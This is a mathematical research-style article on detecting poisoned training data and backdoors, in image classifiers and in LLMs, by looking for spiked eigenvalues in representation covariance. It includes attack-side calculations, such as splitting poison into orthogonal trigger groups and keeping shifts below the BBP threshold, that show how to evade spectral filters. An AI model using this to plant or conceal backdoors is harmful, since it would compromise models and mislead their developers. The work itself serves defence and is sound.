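# Spiked-covariance theory of spectral detection of poisoned data and backdoors

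## Poisoned training data and the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change what a machine-learning model learns. It can plant a backdoor, or trojan, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a few pixels in an image or a phrase in a text. Spectral detection methods look for the poisoned examples in a training set. The defender collects the numbers that a network computes internally for each example, calculates their covariance matrix (a table of how the numbers vary together), and looks for an eigenvalue too large to be due to chance. Spiked-covariance theory is the part of random matrix theory that predicts when such an eigenvalue appears and how closely the corresponding eigenvector points towards the poisoned examples.

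### Trucks with the label "deer"

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with ten classes and 5,000 training images per class. The attacker takes some images of trucks, gives one pixel at a fixed position a fixed colour, labels the images "deer" and adds them to the training data. A network trained on this mixture learns to recognise deer from the 5,000 correctly labelled examples, but it also learns to classify images with the pixel as deer. With 250 poisoned images, the network classified 92% of ordinary test images correctly and put 89% of the test images with the pixel in the attacker's chosen class. With 125, the attack still succeeded 63% of the time.

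Let ε be the fraction of examples in a class that are poisoned, measured after the poisoned examples are added. If 250 poisoned images are added to 5,000 clean ones, ε is 250/5,250, or about 4.8%.

The assumptions about what the attacker and defender can do come from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. The attacker sees the training data and knows the network architecture and training method, but the user does the training. The attacker must also be able to add the trigger to an input once the model is in use. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. The defender has the whole training set, but does not know which examples are poisoned and has no guaranteed clean set to compare it with.

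The first attack of this kind, described in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), assumed a stronger attacker, who does all the training for the user. The user gets back a network that reads a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign. The attacker may even set the network's weights by hand. Spectral detection does not apply directly to this case, because the user may never have the poisoned examples whose covariance would reveal them.

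Developers normally check a new model on held-out test images, which do not carry the attacker's pixel and so never trigger the backdoor. The backdoored networks of Tran and colleagues scored 92–93% on the CIFAR-10 test set, the same as networks trained on clean data. NIST points out that poisoning meant to make a model worse at everything is easier to catch, because it lowers the standard performance metrics. Someone who looked through the deer folder would spot the trucks, but there are only 250 of them among some 50,000 training images. Later attackers have also used images whose labels look right, though they usually need more of them.

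The training text of a language model is too large to check by hand. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included documents in which gibberish follows a trigger phrase. A hundred such documents did not produce a backdoor, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

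### The shape of a cloud of points

A chosen layer of a network turns each example into a vector of d numbers, its representation. In the experiments of Hayase and colleagues, d is 4,096, but the geometry can be seen with d = 2, when each deer image is a point on a sheet of paper and the class is a cloud of points. The mean is the centre of the cloud. The covariance matrix is a 2 × 2 table. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the horizontal and vertical coordinates. The other two entries are both the covariance of the two coordinates, which is positive when points farther to the right tend to be higher.

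Suppose this matrix, Σ, has 3 in both diagonal entries and 1 in the other two. The variance of the cloud along a vector v of length one is vᵀΣv. This is 3 along either edge of the paper. It is largest, at 4, along the 45° line that rises to the right, and smallest, at 2, along the 45° line that falls to the right. The cloud is a tilted ellipse, and these two lines are its long and short axes. The directions of the axes are the eigenvectors of Σ, and the variances along them, 4 and 2, are its eigenvalues. The matrix stretches an eigenvector v without turning it, so Σv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue.

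Principal component analysis, which goes back to a 1901 paper by Karl Pearson, finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of most variance at right angles to it, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, in decreasing order of eigenvalue. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) show in *Mathematics of Data Science* that the first direction is also the direction of the best-fitting straight line, the one with the smallest total squared distance to the points.

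Now add the trucks. If the network has learned to react to the pixel, their representations form a second, much smaller cloud, whose mean differs from the mean of the clean cloud by a vector Δ. The two clouds together stretch further in the direction of Δ than either does alone, and the extra variance is easy to compute. Whether an example is poisoned is a yes-or-no variable with variance ε(1−ε). A "yes" moves the example by Δ on average. The mixture therefore gains variance ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² along Δ and nothing at right angles to it. When both clouds have the same variance σ² in every direction, the covariance matrix of the mixture is

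σ²(I + θuuᵀ), with θ = ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖²/σ²,

where I is the identity matrix and u is the vector of length one along Δ. The largest eigenvalue is σ²(1+θ), its eigenvector is u, and the other d − 1 eigenvalues all equal σ². The number θ is the spike strength, the variance that the poisoned group adds in units of the clean variance. With 250 trucks among the deer and the two means five standard deviations apart, θ is about 1.13, so the poison more than doubles the variance along Δ.

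Tran and colleagues used this effect to build the top-direction filter, a detector that removes the examples with the largest squared projections on the top eigenvector. They applied it to representations because the signal in the raw pixels was too weak. They explain that training amplifies whatever predicts the label, and the trigger predicts it very well. By the formula for θ, the spike strength is nearly proportional to ε when ε is small. If 250 poisoned documents are enough for an attack regardless of the amount of clean text, the spike therefore weakens and becomes harder to detect as training sets grow, unless ‖Δ‖ grows enough to compensate.

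### Eigenvalues that scatter by chance

The results so far concern the true covariance matrix, which an unlimited supply of examples would give. A defender has only n examples x₁, …, xₙ with average x̄, and estimates the true matrix with the sample covariance matrix, (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ. This estimate converges to the true matrix if d stays fixed while n grows, but not if d remains comparable to n. *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis* (Johnstone, 2001) gives an extreme case with ten examples, each having ten independent features of variance 1. Every true eigenvalue is 1, but the sample eigenvalues ranged from 0.003 to 3.07, a ratio of about 1,000.

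The scatter comes from the search over directions. If the defender fixes one direction in advance, 5,000 examples typically give the variance along it to within about 2%. But the top eigenvector is the direction with the largest sample variance in a space of perhaps thousands of dimensions, and along some directions in such a space the random errors add up. Similarly, the smallest eigenvalue is the variance along the direction in which the examples happen to lie closest together. The average eigenvalue hardly moves, because the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the d feature variances, which the sample gets nearly right.

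Marchenko and Pastur worked out the pattern of this scatter in 1967. Let γ = d/n be the number of features per example. Suppose that the true variance is 1 in every direction, and let n and d both grow while γ stays at some fixed value no greater than 1. The histogram of the sample eigenvalues then settles on the curve

f(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πγλ), with λ₋ = (1 − √γ)² and λ₊ = (1 + √γ)²,

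for λ between λ₋ and λ₊, and on zero everywhere else. This range is the bulk, and its upper end λ₊ is the bulk edge. If the clean variance is σ² instead of 1, both ends grow by the factor σ².

At γ = 0.1, for example with 500 features and 5,000 examples, the bulk runs from 0.47 to 1.73. At γ = 0.8, with 4,000 features and the same number of examples, it runs from 0.01 to 3.59. The deer class is close to the second case, with 4,096 features and 5,250 examples (γ ≈ 0.78). Even without poison, principal component analysis would therefore find a direction in this class whose sample variance is about three and a half times its true variance.

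The spike in the truck example had a true variance of 2.13, well inside that range. It may still be detectable, because sampling inflates the spiked eigenvalue too, and that eigenvalue separates from the bulk once θ exceeds √γ, the BBP threshold (named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché). The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the histogram as a whole and allows a few outliers. Johnstone notes that the largest eigenvalue settles at the edge only if the entries of the data have mean zero and a finite fourth moment. Features with very heavy tails can therefore mislead a defender who relies on the bulk edge, by producing large eigenvalues even in a clean class.

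### Equal variances plus a few larger ones

One of Johnstone's examples was a set of 162 speech recordings with 256 numbers each. Three eigenvalues were clearly larger than the rest, but it was hard to tell how many of the next few reflected real structure. For such cases he proposed a "spiked" covariance model, in which a fixed number r of the true eigenvalues are greater than 1 and all the rest equal 1. The class containing the trucks fits this model with r = 1 once its covariance matrix is divided by σ². The textbook version has normally distributed data along the spiked direction, whereas a poisoned class has two groups there. The covariance matrix is the same in both cases, but only the poisoned class contains a separate group to detect.

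The assumption of equal clean variances fits trained networks rather poorly. Hayase and colleagues found that the direction separating poisoned from clean examples often has much smaller variance than the class's top direction, which is the one the filter uses.

Researchers brought mathematics to the poisoning problem separately from robust statistics and random matrix theory. Theoretical computer scientists had only recently found fast algorithms for estimating even a mean in high dimensions among outliers when Tran, Li and Mądry applied the tools of robust statistics to backdoors. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) surveys those algorithms. Random matrix theory came later. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) treats the poison as a low-rank addition to a random data matrix, and *When Stronger Triggers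 Backfire* (2026) presents a high-dimensional theory of backdoor attacks.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Exact calculations in random models assume a distribution for the clean and the poisoned features and let n and d grow together. They give precise values, such as the bulk edge of 3.59, and can locate the exact point at which the top eigenvalue stops being useful for detection. These results depend on the assumed distribution, which an attacker need not follow.

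Worst-case guarantees drop that assumption for the attacker's part of the data. An adversary may place a fraction ε of the points anywhere, and the theorem bounds the damage that remains. Robust statistics began with Huber, Tukey and Hampel in the 1960s and 1970s, but guarantees for finite samples in high dimensions are mostly from the past decade, according to the history in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026). Such a bound covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet, provided the clean data satisfy the theorem's assumptions. However, it is usually too coarse to determine whether a defense can handle 250 trucks among 5,000 deer.

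Some detectors work in theory but are impractical because they would have to try an astronomical number of possibilities. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes three regimes that many problems share: an impossible one, where no method can succeed; a hard one, where some method succeeds but no known polynomial-time algorithm does; and an easy one. The evidence for a hard regime is indirect. Researchers either show that a fast algorithm would also solve another problem they believe is hard, or prove that a broad class of algorithms fails, and these approaches sometimes disagree about the same problem. Most of this work also assumes independent, homogeneous, uncontaminated data, so it fits poisoning poorly.

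Whether a backdoor works is a separate question from whether it can be detected, but a poisoned group too faint to show in the covariance may also be too faint for the network to learn from. Solvable models of the attack replace the network with a learner simple enough to analyze exactly, such as the linear regression of Granziol and Flynn. They derive the trigger's success rate from the poisoned share of the data and the strength of the trigger, which also determine how visible the poison is. One can then ask whether any attack on that learner is both effective and hidden, but the mathematics does not show that the answer carries over to a deep network.

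Experiments use real features, which have unequal variances, and real networks that amplify the trigger. They can refute a prediction, or show that a filter removes nearly all the poison from a particular data set, but they cannot rule out attacks that nobody tried. NIST likewise warns that developers in this field adopt many defences because they appear to work, without any guarantee, and that new attack techniques may defeat them. It also reports that cleaning the training data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of it than against stealthy attacks, as the factor ε in the spike strength would suggest.

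## Exact theory: when a poisoned group produces a separate eigenvalue

The formula for the spike strength θ assumed that clean and poisoned examples scatter equally in all directions. The covariance matrix of a poisoned class has a simple form without that assumption too. Let the clean examples have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ_clean, and let the poisoned ones have mean μ + Δ and covariance matrix Σ_poison. The mean of the whole class is then μ + εΔ. The clean group's mean lies at −εΔ from it and the poisoned group's mean at (1−ε)Δ. Weighted by group size, these offsets contribute

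(1−ε)·ε²ΔΔᵀ + ε·(1−ε)²ΔΔᵀ = ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ

to the covariance. The scatter of each group around its own mean contributes the rest:

Σ = (1−ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ.

This holds for any two distributions with finite variances. The last term has rank one, because all its variance lies along Δ. If Σ_clean and Σ_poison both equal σ²I, the formula reduces to the one-spike matrix σ²(I + θuuᵀ).

Something similar happens in trained networks. In one experiment, Tran and colleagues used planes labeled "bird" as the poison. The three largest singular values, which measure the spread along the top three directions, were 1,194, 1,116 and 968 for the clean birds, and 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130 with the planes added. The second and third values with the poison are close to the first and second clean values, as if the poison had added a new largest value and moved the others down a place.

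### The BBP transition

With unlimited data, even the faintest spike would have the largest eigenvalue, but with n examples the BBP threshold applies. Suppose that n and d grow while γ = d/n stays fixed. The top eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix then converges to

- σ²(1 + √γ)², the bulk edge, if θ ≤ √γ;
- σ²(1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ) if θ > √γ.

Up to the threshold, the top eigenvalue converges to the same value as in a clean class. The second expression multiplies out to σ²(1 + γ + θ + γ/θ). It is smallest at θ = √γ, where it equals the bulk edge, so the eigenvalue emerges from the bulk gradually as the poison gets stronger. For a very strong spike, it is close to σ²(1 + θ + γ), which exceeds the true variance by γσ².

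In *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2008) proved this for complex Gaussian data with at least as many examples as features. They also found that the top eigenvalue varies from sample to sample by an amount of order n^(−2/3) up to the threshold and n^(−1/2) above it. They conjectured that the threshold is the same for real data.

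Network features are real numbers and rarely Gaussian, so applying the theory to them requires extending the complex result. In *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, Baik and Silverstein (2004) proved the same threshold and limits for real-valued data and any ratio of features to examples. Their theorem covers any data, Gaussian or not, that a linear transformation can produce from independent, identically distributed entries with a finite fourth moment. They also simulated 1,000 features and 2,000 examples with spikes of strength 2 and 3, for which the theory predicts outliers at 3.75 and 4.67. A Gaussian sample gave 3.78 and 4.59, and a sample built from entries of −1 and 1 gave 3.76 and 4.67. With only 100 features and 200 examples, the Gaussian values were 3.55 and 4.66.

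Below the threshold, the top eigenvalue has the same limit and the same limiting fluctuations as in data without a spike. *The largest eigenvalues of sample covariance matrices for a spiked population* (Féral and Péché, 2018) proved this for real data with symmetric, light-tailed entries. For such data, no cutoff on the top eigenvalue can distinguish a weakly poisoned class from a clean one in the limit.

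These models do not quite fit the two groups of a poisoned class. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2012) covers the model that does fit, a noise matrix plus a fixed low-rank matrix. After the defender subtracts the class mean, each poisoned row is noise plus (1−ε)Δ, and each clean row is noise minus εΔ. The noiseless parts form a rank-one matrix with singular value σ√(nθ), and the theorem gives the same threshold and outlier as before. When the noise is Gaussian with equal variance in all directions, the low-rank matrix can be any fixed matrix. An attacker therefore gains nothing by choosing a particular direction for Δ, because only its length and the number of poisoned examples affect the result.

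### Why a weak spike stays in the bulk

Baik and colleagues obtained the critical value from a long calculation and wrote that they had no intuitive reason for it yet. A shorter argument, which Bandeira and colleagues present in their textbook, makes it easier to see. Take σ = 1. Let W be the sample covariance matrix that the class would have without the spike, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d. With the spike, the sample covariance matrix has the same eigenvalues as W(I + θuuᵀ). Suppose that λ is one of these, lies outside the bulk and has eigenvector v:

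W(I + θuuᵀ)v = λv.

Subtracting Wv from both sides gives θWu(uᵀv) = (λI − W)v. Since λ is not an eigenvalue of W, one can multiply by the inverse of λI − W, then by uᵀ, and cancel the number uᵀv. This leaves

uᵀ(λI − W)⁻¹Wu = 1/θ.

Now write u in terms of the eigenvectors of W. The left side becomes a sum of the terms λᵢ/(λ − λᵢ), each with a weight equal to the squared cosine between u and the i-th eigenvector. The noise has no preferred direction, so in high dimensions each weight is close to 1/d. The left side is then simply the average of λᵢ/(λ − λᵢ) over the bulk, and the Marchenko–Pastur law gives its value:

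T(λ) = [λ − 1 − γ − √((λ − λ₋)(λ − λ₊))] / (2γ).

An outlier must satisfy T(λ) = 1/θ. T is nearly zero far to the right of the bulk and rises to 1/√γ as λ moves left to the bulk edge. If θ is less than √γ, then 1/θ is greater than 1/√γ, so no outlier exists. If θ is greater than √γ, the equation has exactly one solution above the edge, and solving the quadratic gives λ = (1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ).

T stays finite at the edge of the bulk because the density of eigenvalues falls to zero there like a square root. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2018), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, extend the argument to bulks of almost any shape, provided that the spike has no special alignment with the noise. The threshold is then 1 divided by the value of T at the edge. If the density dropped abruptly from a positive value to zero at the edge, T would be infinite there and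 even the weakest spike would produce an outlier.

A defender can also invert the formula to estimate θ from an observed outlier eigenvalue. This gives the product ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖²/σ², but not ε and ‖Δ‖/σ separately. In the deer class, a spike of strength 2.9 could come from 250 poisoned images with a shift of 8σ or from 125 with a shift of about 11σ.

### How far the poison must move

In terms of the shift, the condition for a separate eigenvalue is

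‖Δ‖² > σ²√γ / (ε(1−ε)).

The figures below are calculated from this formula using the sizes of the CIFAR-10 deer class, with 5,000 clean images and d = 4,096. They assume an ideal class with equal variances and are not experimental results.

| Poisoned images | n | ε | √γ | Shift needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5,500 | 9.1% | 0.863 | 3.2σ |
| 250 | 5,250 | 4.8% | 0.883 | 4.4σ |
| 125 | 5,125 | 2.4% | 0.894 | 6.1σ |
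| 64 | 5,064 | 1.3% | 0.899 | 8.5σ |

A shift of 4.4σ is small in 4,096 dimensions, where a clean example typically lies √4,096 = 64 standard deviations from its class mean. The shift raises a poisoned example's squared distance from the clean mean by only about 19σ², while chance makes that squared distance vary by about 90σ² between examples. The covariance matrix can reveal a shift that no single example shows, because all 250 poisoned examples are shifted in the same direction.

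In the earlier example, with 250 poisoned images and a shift of 5σ, the formula gives an outlier at 3.60σ², barely above the bulk edge of 3.55σ². A shift of 8σ would move it to 4.95σ². With 125 images and a shift of 5σ, θ is 0.59, which is too small to produce an outlier.

Tran and colleagues proved that the top-direction filter can remove nearly all the poison if ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε. This puts the threshold for ‖Δ‖ at 11.2σ for 250 poisoned images and 15.7σ for 125, about two and a half times the values in the table. Removing that much poison takes more than a visible eigenvalue. Their lemma holds for any two distributions whose variance is at most σ² in every direction. It concerns the true covariance matrix, so it does not depend on the number of features. They did not try to minimize the constant 6.

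When the k poisoned examples are a small part of the class, the condition is roughly

‖Δ‖/σ > (dn)^(1/4) / √k.

Halving the number of poisoned examples therefore raises the necessary shift by about 40%. Adding clean data also helps the attacker, but slowly. If the class had 80,000 clean images instead of 5,000, the same 250 poisoned ones would need a shift of 8.5σ to produce a separate eigenvalue. The 250-document attacks on language models would still produce one only if the shift grew as the fourth root of the number of examples. A defender can lower the necessary shift by using fewer features. With 256 features instead of 4,096, a shift of 2.2σ would be enough if the smaller representation preserved the shift.

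### Splitting the poison into several groups

An attacker can also split the poisoned images into m groups and put the coloured pixel in a different place for each group, as in the m-way pixel attack that Hayase and colleagues describe. Once the model is in use, the attacker adds all m pixels to an input, which makes the trigger stronger.

Suppose that the m groups are equally large and that their shifts have the same length ‖Δ‖ and are at right angles to one another. The differences between the group means then add variance in m directions instead of one. In m − 1 of these directions the spike strength is ε‖Δ‖²/(mσ²), where ε is still the total poisoned share, and in the last one it is smaller by the factor 1 − ε. Each group is about as visible as it would be alone, and the groups do not help one another. Baik and Silverstein proved that each spike above the threshold produces its own outlier,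 in the same place as if the others were absent, and that spikes below it produce none. All the groups disappear into the bulk when

m ≥ ε‖Δ‖² / (σ²√γ).

With 250 poisoned images and a shift of 5σ, the right side is 1.35, so splitting the images into two groups is enough to leave no outlier eigenvalues. With a shift of 8σ, it is 3.45, so three groups would give three outliers and four would give none. Splitting hurts the attacker only if smaller groups make a weaker backdoor, which depends on how the model learns and can't be determined from the covariance matrix.

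If the shifts are not at right angles, the groups' contributions to the variance partly add up. When every pair of shifts has cosine ρ, the strongest spike has strength ε(1−ε)(1 + (m−1)ρ)‖Δ‖²/(mσ²). Two groups with a shift of 5σ then become visible again once ρ exceeds about 0.56. To stay hidden, an attacker therefore needs triggers that shift the network's representations in different directions, even though they all lead to the same label.

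*Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization* (Banks, Moore and colleagues, 2017) gives the corresponding result for data made up entirely of k equally large groups with random centres. An eigenvalue separates only if the squared distance of the centres from the overall mean exceeds (k − 1)√γ in units of the noise variance. The paper also proves that, when there are many groups, some methods can detect them below this threshold, though perhaps only very slow methods can.

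Experiments show that splitting the poison into groups works against the top-direction filter. Hayase and colleagues report that with 500 poisoned images, the filter removed 94% of the poison in the ordinary pixel attack. When they split the poison into two groups, most of it escaped, and the backdoor still worked on 91% of the test images with the trigger. The spikes may still have been above the threshold, because the filter uses a single direction and two groups can produce two outliers that one direction does not capture. A defender who examined several top eigenvectors could still find such groups, but not groups whose spikes are too weak to produce eigenvalues outside the bulk.

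### Poisoned examples with a different spread

The calculations so far assume that the poisoned examples have the same scatter around their mean as the clean ones, but a trigger may change the scatter as well as the mean. The poisoned group's own covariance matrix can affect the sample eigenvalues considerably, even though it has only the small weight ε in the formula for Σ.

Suppose first that the poisoned examples have extra variance τσ² in only one direction. This adds a second spike of strength ετ, which produces a separate eigenvalue if ετ exceeds √γ. With 250 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones, τ would have to be at least 18.5, so a moderate difference in spread along a single direction would not produce a separate eigenvalue.

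A difference in variance across all directions changes the shape of the bulk instead. Benaych-Georges and Couillet (2015), in *Spectral analysis of the Gram matrix of mixture models*, study Gaussian groups with the same mean and different covariance matrices. The bulk no longer follows the Marchenko–Pastur curve. Its shape is determined by a set of equations, one pair for each group, which can be solved quickly by iteration. They prove that no eigenvalue lies clearly outside this bulk. If the 250 poisoned images in the deer class had twice the standard deviation of the clean ones in every direction, the equations would put the upper end of the bulk at about 6.0σ² instead of 3.55σ². The poison would produce about 250 eigenvalues between 3.2σ² and 6.0σ², and a shift in the mean would produce a separate eigenvalue only if it were large enough to put that eigenvalue above them. Poison of this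 kind would be easy to find without any spectral method, because its vectors would be about twice as long as the clean ones. Tran and colleagues found that the lengths of clean and poisoned representations overlapped substantially in their networks, so real triggers seem to have a milder effect.

The opposite case, in which the trigger dominates the representation so completely that all 250 poisoned images have the same vector, is more useful to an attacker. Σ hardly changes, but the poisoned rows now contain no noise, so the sample covariance matrix is essentially that of the clean examples plus a fixed rank-one matrix. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's theorem for such sums gives a threshold of approximately √γ(1 + √γ) instead of √γ, so the shift must be about 5.9σ instead of 4.4σ before an eigenvalue separates. Two poisoned classes with nearly the same true covariance matrix can therefore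 differ in whether the poison produces a separate sample eigenvalue. However, a defender could find the 250 identical vectors by looking for duplicates.

### How far to trust the threshold

The boundary at √γ is sharp only in the limit of large n and d. *Spectrum Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on training with differential privacy, simulates the transition at γ = 0.191, where the theoretical threshold is a spike strength of 0.44. With a safety margin for random variation, the test raised an alarm only at a strength of about 0.96, more than twice the threshold. A more careful estimate of where the eigenvalue leaves the bulk came within a few percent of the theoretical value. The shifts in the table above are therefore minimum values, and a cautious defender would need larger ones.

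Real representations also depart from the model. Bandeira and colleagues warn that counting the eigenvalues above the Marchenko–Pastur edge is often too simplistic, because the noise may be non-Gaussian, have an unknown variance, or vary more in some directions than in others. A clean class can also have outliers, because systematic differences within it, such as background and pose in photographs of deer, produce large eigenvalues just as poison does. According to Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, outliers that are already present stay where they are, and a strong enough spike adds one more. The defender might then see six outliers without knowing that the clean class would have had five.

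*Spectrum Is Not Enough* finds that the threshold has no calibrated baseline on the spectra of real networks, because it depends on an assumed shape for the bulk, so a ratio such as "1.3 times the threshold" is undefined there. The figure of 4.4σ has the same limitation, because it depends on the assumption of a single σ.

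## Exact theory: how well the top direction identifies the poisoned examples

An eigenvalue outside the bulk suggests that a class contains a separate group, but it does not identify the group's members. The top-direction filter tries to identify them by subtracting the class mean from each example and projecting the result onto the top eigenvector. For a range of spike strengths, the eigenvalue lies outside the bulk but the filter still misses most of the poisoned examples.

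### Two overlaps

Two angles describe the accuracy of the filter. The first is the angle in feature space between the top eigenvector and the true shift Δ. The second is the angle in example space between the vector of n projections, one per example, and the vector of true labels, which has the value 1−ε for each poisoned example and −ε for each clean one. The squared cosine of the second angle measures how well the projections reproduce the labels.

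If n and d grow while γ stays fixed, and θ is greater than √γ, the overlaps converge to

- (θ² − γ) / (θ(θ + γ)) between the top eigenvector and Δ;
- (θ² − γ) / (θ(θ + 1)) between the projections and the labels.

Both are zero if θ is at or below the threshold √γ. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi derive both formulas for a fixed rank-one matrix plus Gaussian noise, although their θ is the square root of the spike strength. The eigenvector formula is older. Paul (2007), in *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model*, described the phase transition of the sample eigenvectors for Gaussian data. Johnstone and Yang (2018), in *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models*, give the limit as (1 − γ/θ²)/(1 + γ/θ), the same expression, and prove it without assuming Gaussian data. Their version allows the coordinate along the spike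 to have any distribution with a finite fourth moment, so it can be a mixture of a large clean group and a small poisoned one.

The argument used to find the threshold also explains why the overlap vanishes there. Up to a stretch along the true direction u, the top eigenvector is proportional to (λI − W)⁻¹Wu, where W is the sample covariance matrix without the spike. Each noise eigenvector contributes to it in proportion to λᵢ/(λ − λᵢ). The component along u depends on the average of these factors, which stays finite as λ falls to the bulk edge, but the vector's squared length depends on the average of their squares, which grows without limit because so many noise eigenvalues lie close to λ. The top eigenvector therefore consists almost entirely of noise directions. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi use the same reasoning for bulks of other shapes.

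The two formulas differ only in the denominator, so the labels are easier to recover than the direction when d is greater than n. With γ = 100 and θ = 20, the overlap is 0.71 for the labels and only 0.13 for the direction. *An $\ell_p$ theory of PCA and spectral clustering* (2020) likewise concludes that, for two groups of equal size, clustering the examples should be easier than estimating the group means. For the deer class, where γ is 0.78, the two overlaps are nearly equal.

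### From the overlap to the share of poison removed

The overlap is an average over all examples, and a filter also needs to know how individual scores scatter. Zhong, Su and Fan (2020), in *Empirical Bayes PCA in high dimensions*, give an approximation for each entry. Let q be the overlap between the projections and the labels, and scale both vectors so that their mean square is 1. The score of example i is then approximately

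√q · ℓᵢ + √(1 − q) · zᵢ,

where zᵢ is standard Gaussian noise and ℓᵢ is √((1−ε)/ε) for a poisoned example and −√(ε/(1−ε)) for a clean one. The noise takes this simple form because Gaussian data favour no direction. *Optimality of Spectral Clustering in the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2019) proves that the part of the singular vector at right angles to the true labels has a direction independent of the part along them.

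The two values of ℓᵢ differ by 1/√(ε(1−ε)). Dividing the gap between the groups by the standard deviation of the noise gives

g = √(q/(1−q)) / √(ε(1−ε)) = √[(θ² − γ) / ((θ + γ)ε(1−ε))].

The separation between the two groups' scores, in standard deviations, equals ‖Δ‖/σ times the cosine of the angle between the top eigenvector and Δ. Scoring along Δ itself would give the full ‖Δ‖/σ, and the cosine is the loss from error in the estimated direction. There is no further loss from computing the eigenvector on the same examples that it scores. The eigenvector partly follows their noise, which inflates the noise in the scores by the factor 1 + γ/θ, but the gap between the groups grows by the same factor.

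In units of the noise, clean scores centre on −εg and poisoned scores on (1−ε)g. In the algorithm of Tran and colleagues, the defender removes 1.5 times as many examples as the assumed number of poisoned ones. The cutoff t on the absolute score therefore solves

(1−ε)·P(|z − εg| > t) + ε·P(|z + (1−ε)g| > t) = 1.5ε,

and the filter removes a share P(|z + (1−ε)g| > t) of the poison.

The table applies these formulas to the deer class with 250 poisoned images, so γ is 0.78, ε is 0.048 and the filter removes 375 images. These are calculations for the idealized model, not measurements on a trained network.

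| Spike strength θ | Shift | Overlap with Δ | Overlap with labels | Gap g | Poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4.5σ | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 12% |
| 1.00 | 4.7σ | 0.12 | 0.11 | 1.65 | 37% |
| 1.13 | 5.0σ | 0.23 | 0.21 | 2.41 | 61% |
| 1.50 | 5.8σ | 0.43 | 0.39 | 3.77 | 92% |
| 2.00 | 6.6σ | 0.58 | 0.54 | 5.05 | over 99% |
| 2.90 | 8.0σ | 0.72 | 0.67 | 6.77 | nearly 100% |

Below the threshold of θ = 0.88, the filter does no better than removing 375 images at random, which would catch about 7% of the poison. At θ = 1, it removes 92 poisoned images and 283 clean ones. The eigenvalue is barely visible at a shift of 4.4σ, and the filter removes nearly all the poison at about 6.6σ.

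Most of the missed poison in this range escapes because the top eigenvector is poorly aligned with Δ. With a shift of 5σ, the two are 61° apart, and 98 of the 250 poisoned images escape. If the defender knew Δ and projected the images onto it, the same cut would remove about 99% of the poison.

Squaring the projections also makes detection less effective, because all the poisoned examples lie on the same side of the mean and half of the removed images come from the opposite tail, which contains almost none of them. A defender who removed all 375 images from the poisoned side would catch 50% of the poison at θ = 1 instead of 37%. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, but the small displaced group skews the scores, and in a class of this size the skew would usually be large enough to identify the poisoned side. One-sided removal no longer works if a second group of poisoned examples lies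 on the opposite side.

The guarantee of Tran and colleagues requires a shift of 11.2σ for the same 250 images. Much of the difference comes from their use of Chebyshev's inequality to bound the tails. It holds for any distribution with the given variance, but guarantees only that less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lies more than σ/√ε from the mean, which is 4.6σ here. If the scores are Gaussian, 2σ is enough for the same bound. Their finite-sample version requires at least on the order of d·log(n)/ε examples. For the deer class that is about 740,000, before multiplying by an unspecified constant, so this version probably does not apply to a class of 5,250 images. The exact calculation is valid at this size, but only for noise of the assumed form.

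### What a partial removal leaves behind

How much removing 61% of the poison helps depends on how many poisoned examples the network needs to learn the trigger, because the defender retrains on everything that remains. In the pixel attack of Hayase and colleagues, the attack still succeeded 63% of the time with 125 poisoned images. The filter would leave 158 poisoned images at θ = 1 and 98 with a shift of 5σ.

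*TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for multimodal training data, measures this effect in one of the filter's failure cases. The filter detected most of the poison, but removing only the poison it detected left the attack with a 79% success rate, while removing all the poison lowered it to under 2%. Like any real filter, it also removed some clean examples, which raised the success rate to 92%. The clean examples apparently helped suppress the backdoor, so false alarms can help the attacker as well as waste data.

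The percentage of poison removed can be misleading when the attacker starts with a lot of it. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) studies a system that recognizes spoken commands. Removing 99% of the poison still left 54 examples, and a few dozen were enough to make the attack's success rate rise sharply. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack on models of program code succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. A filter that reduced the poisoned share from 5% to 1% would have removed four fifths of the poison, but probably wouldn't have lowered the success rate of such an attack.

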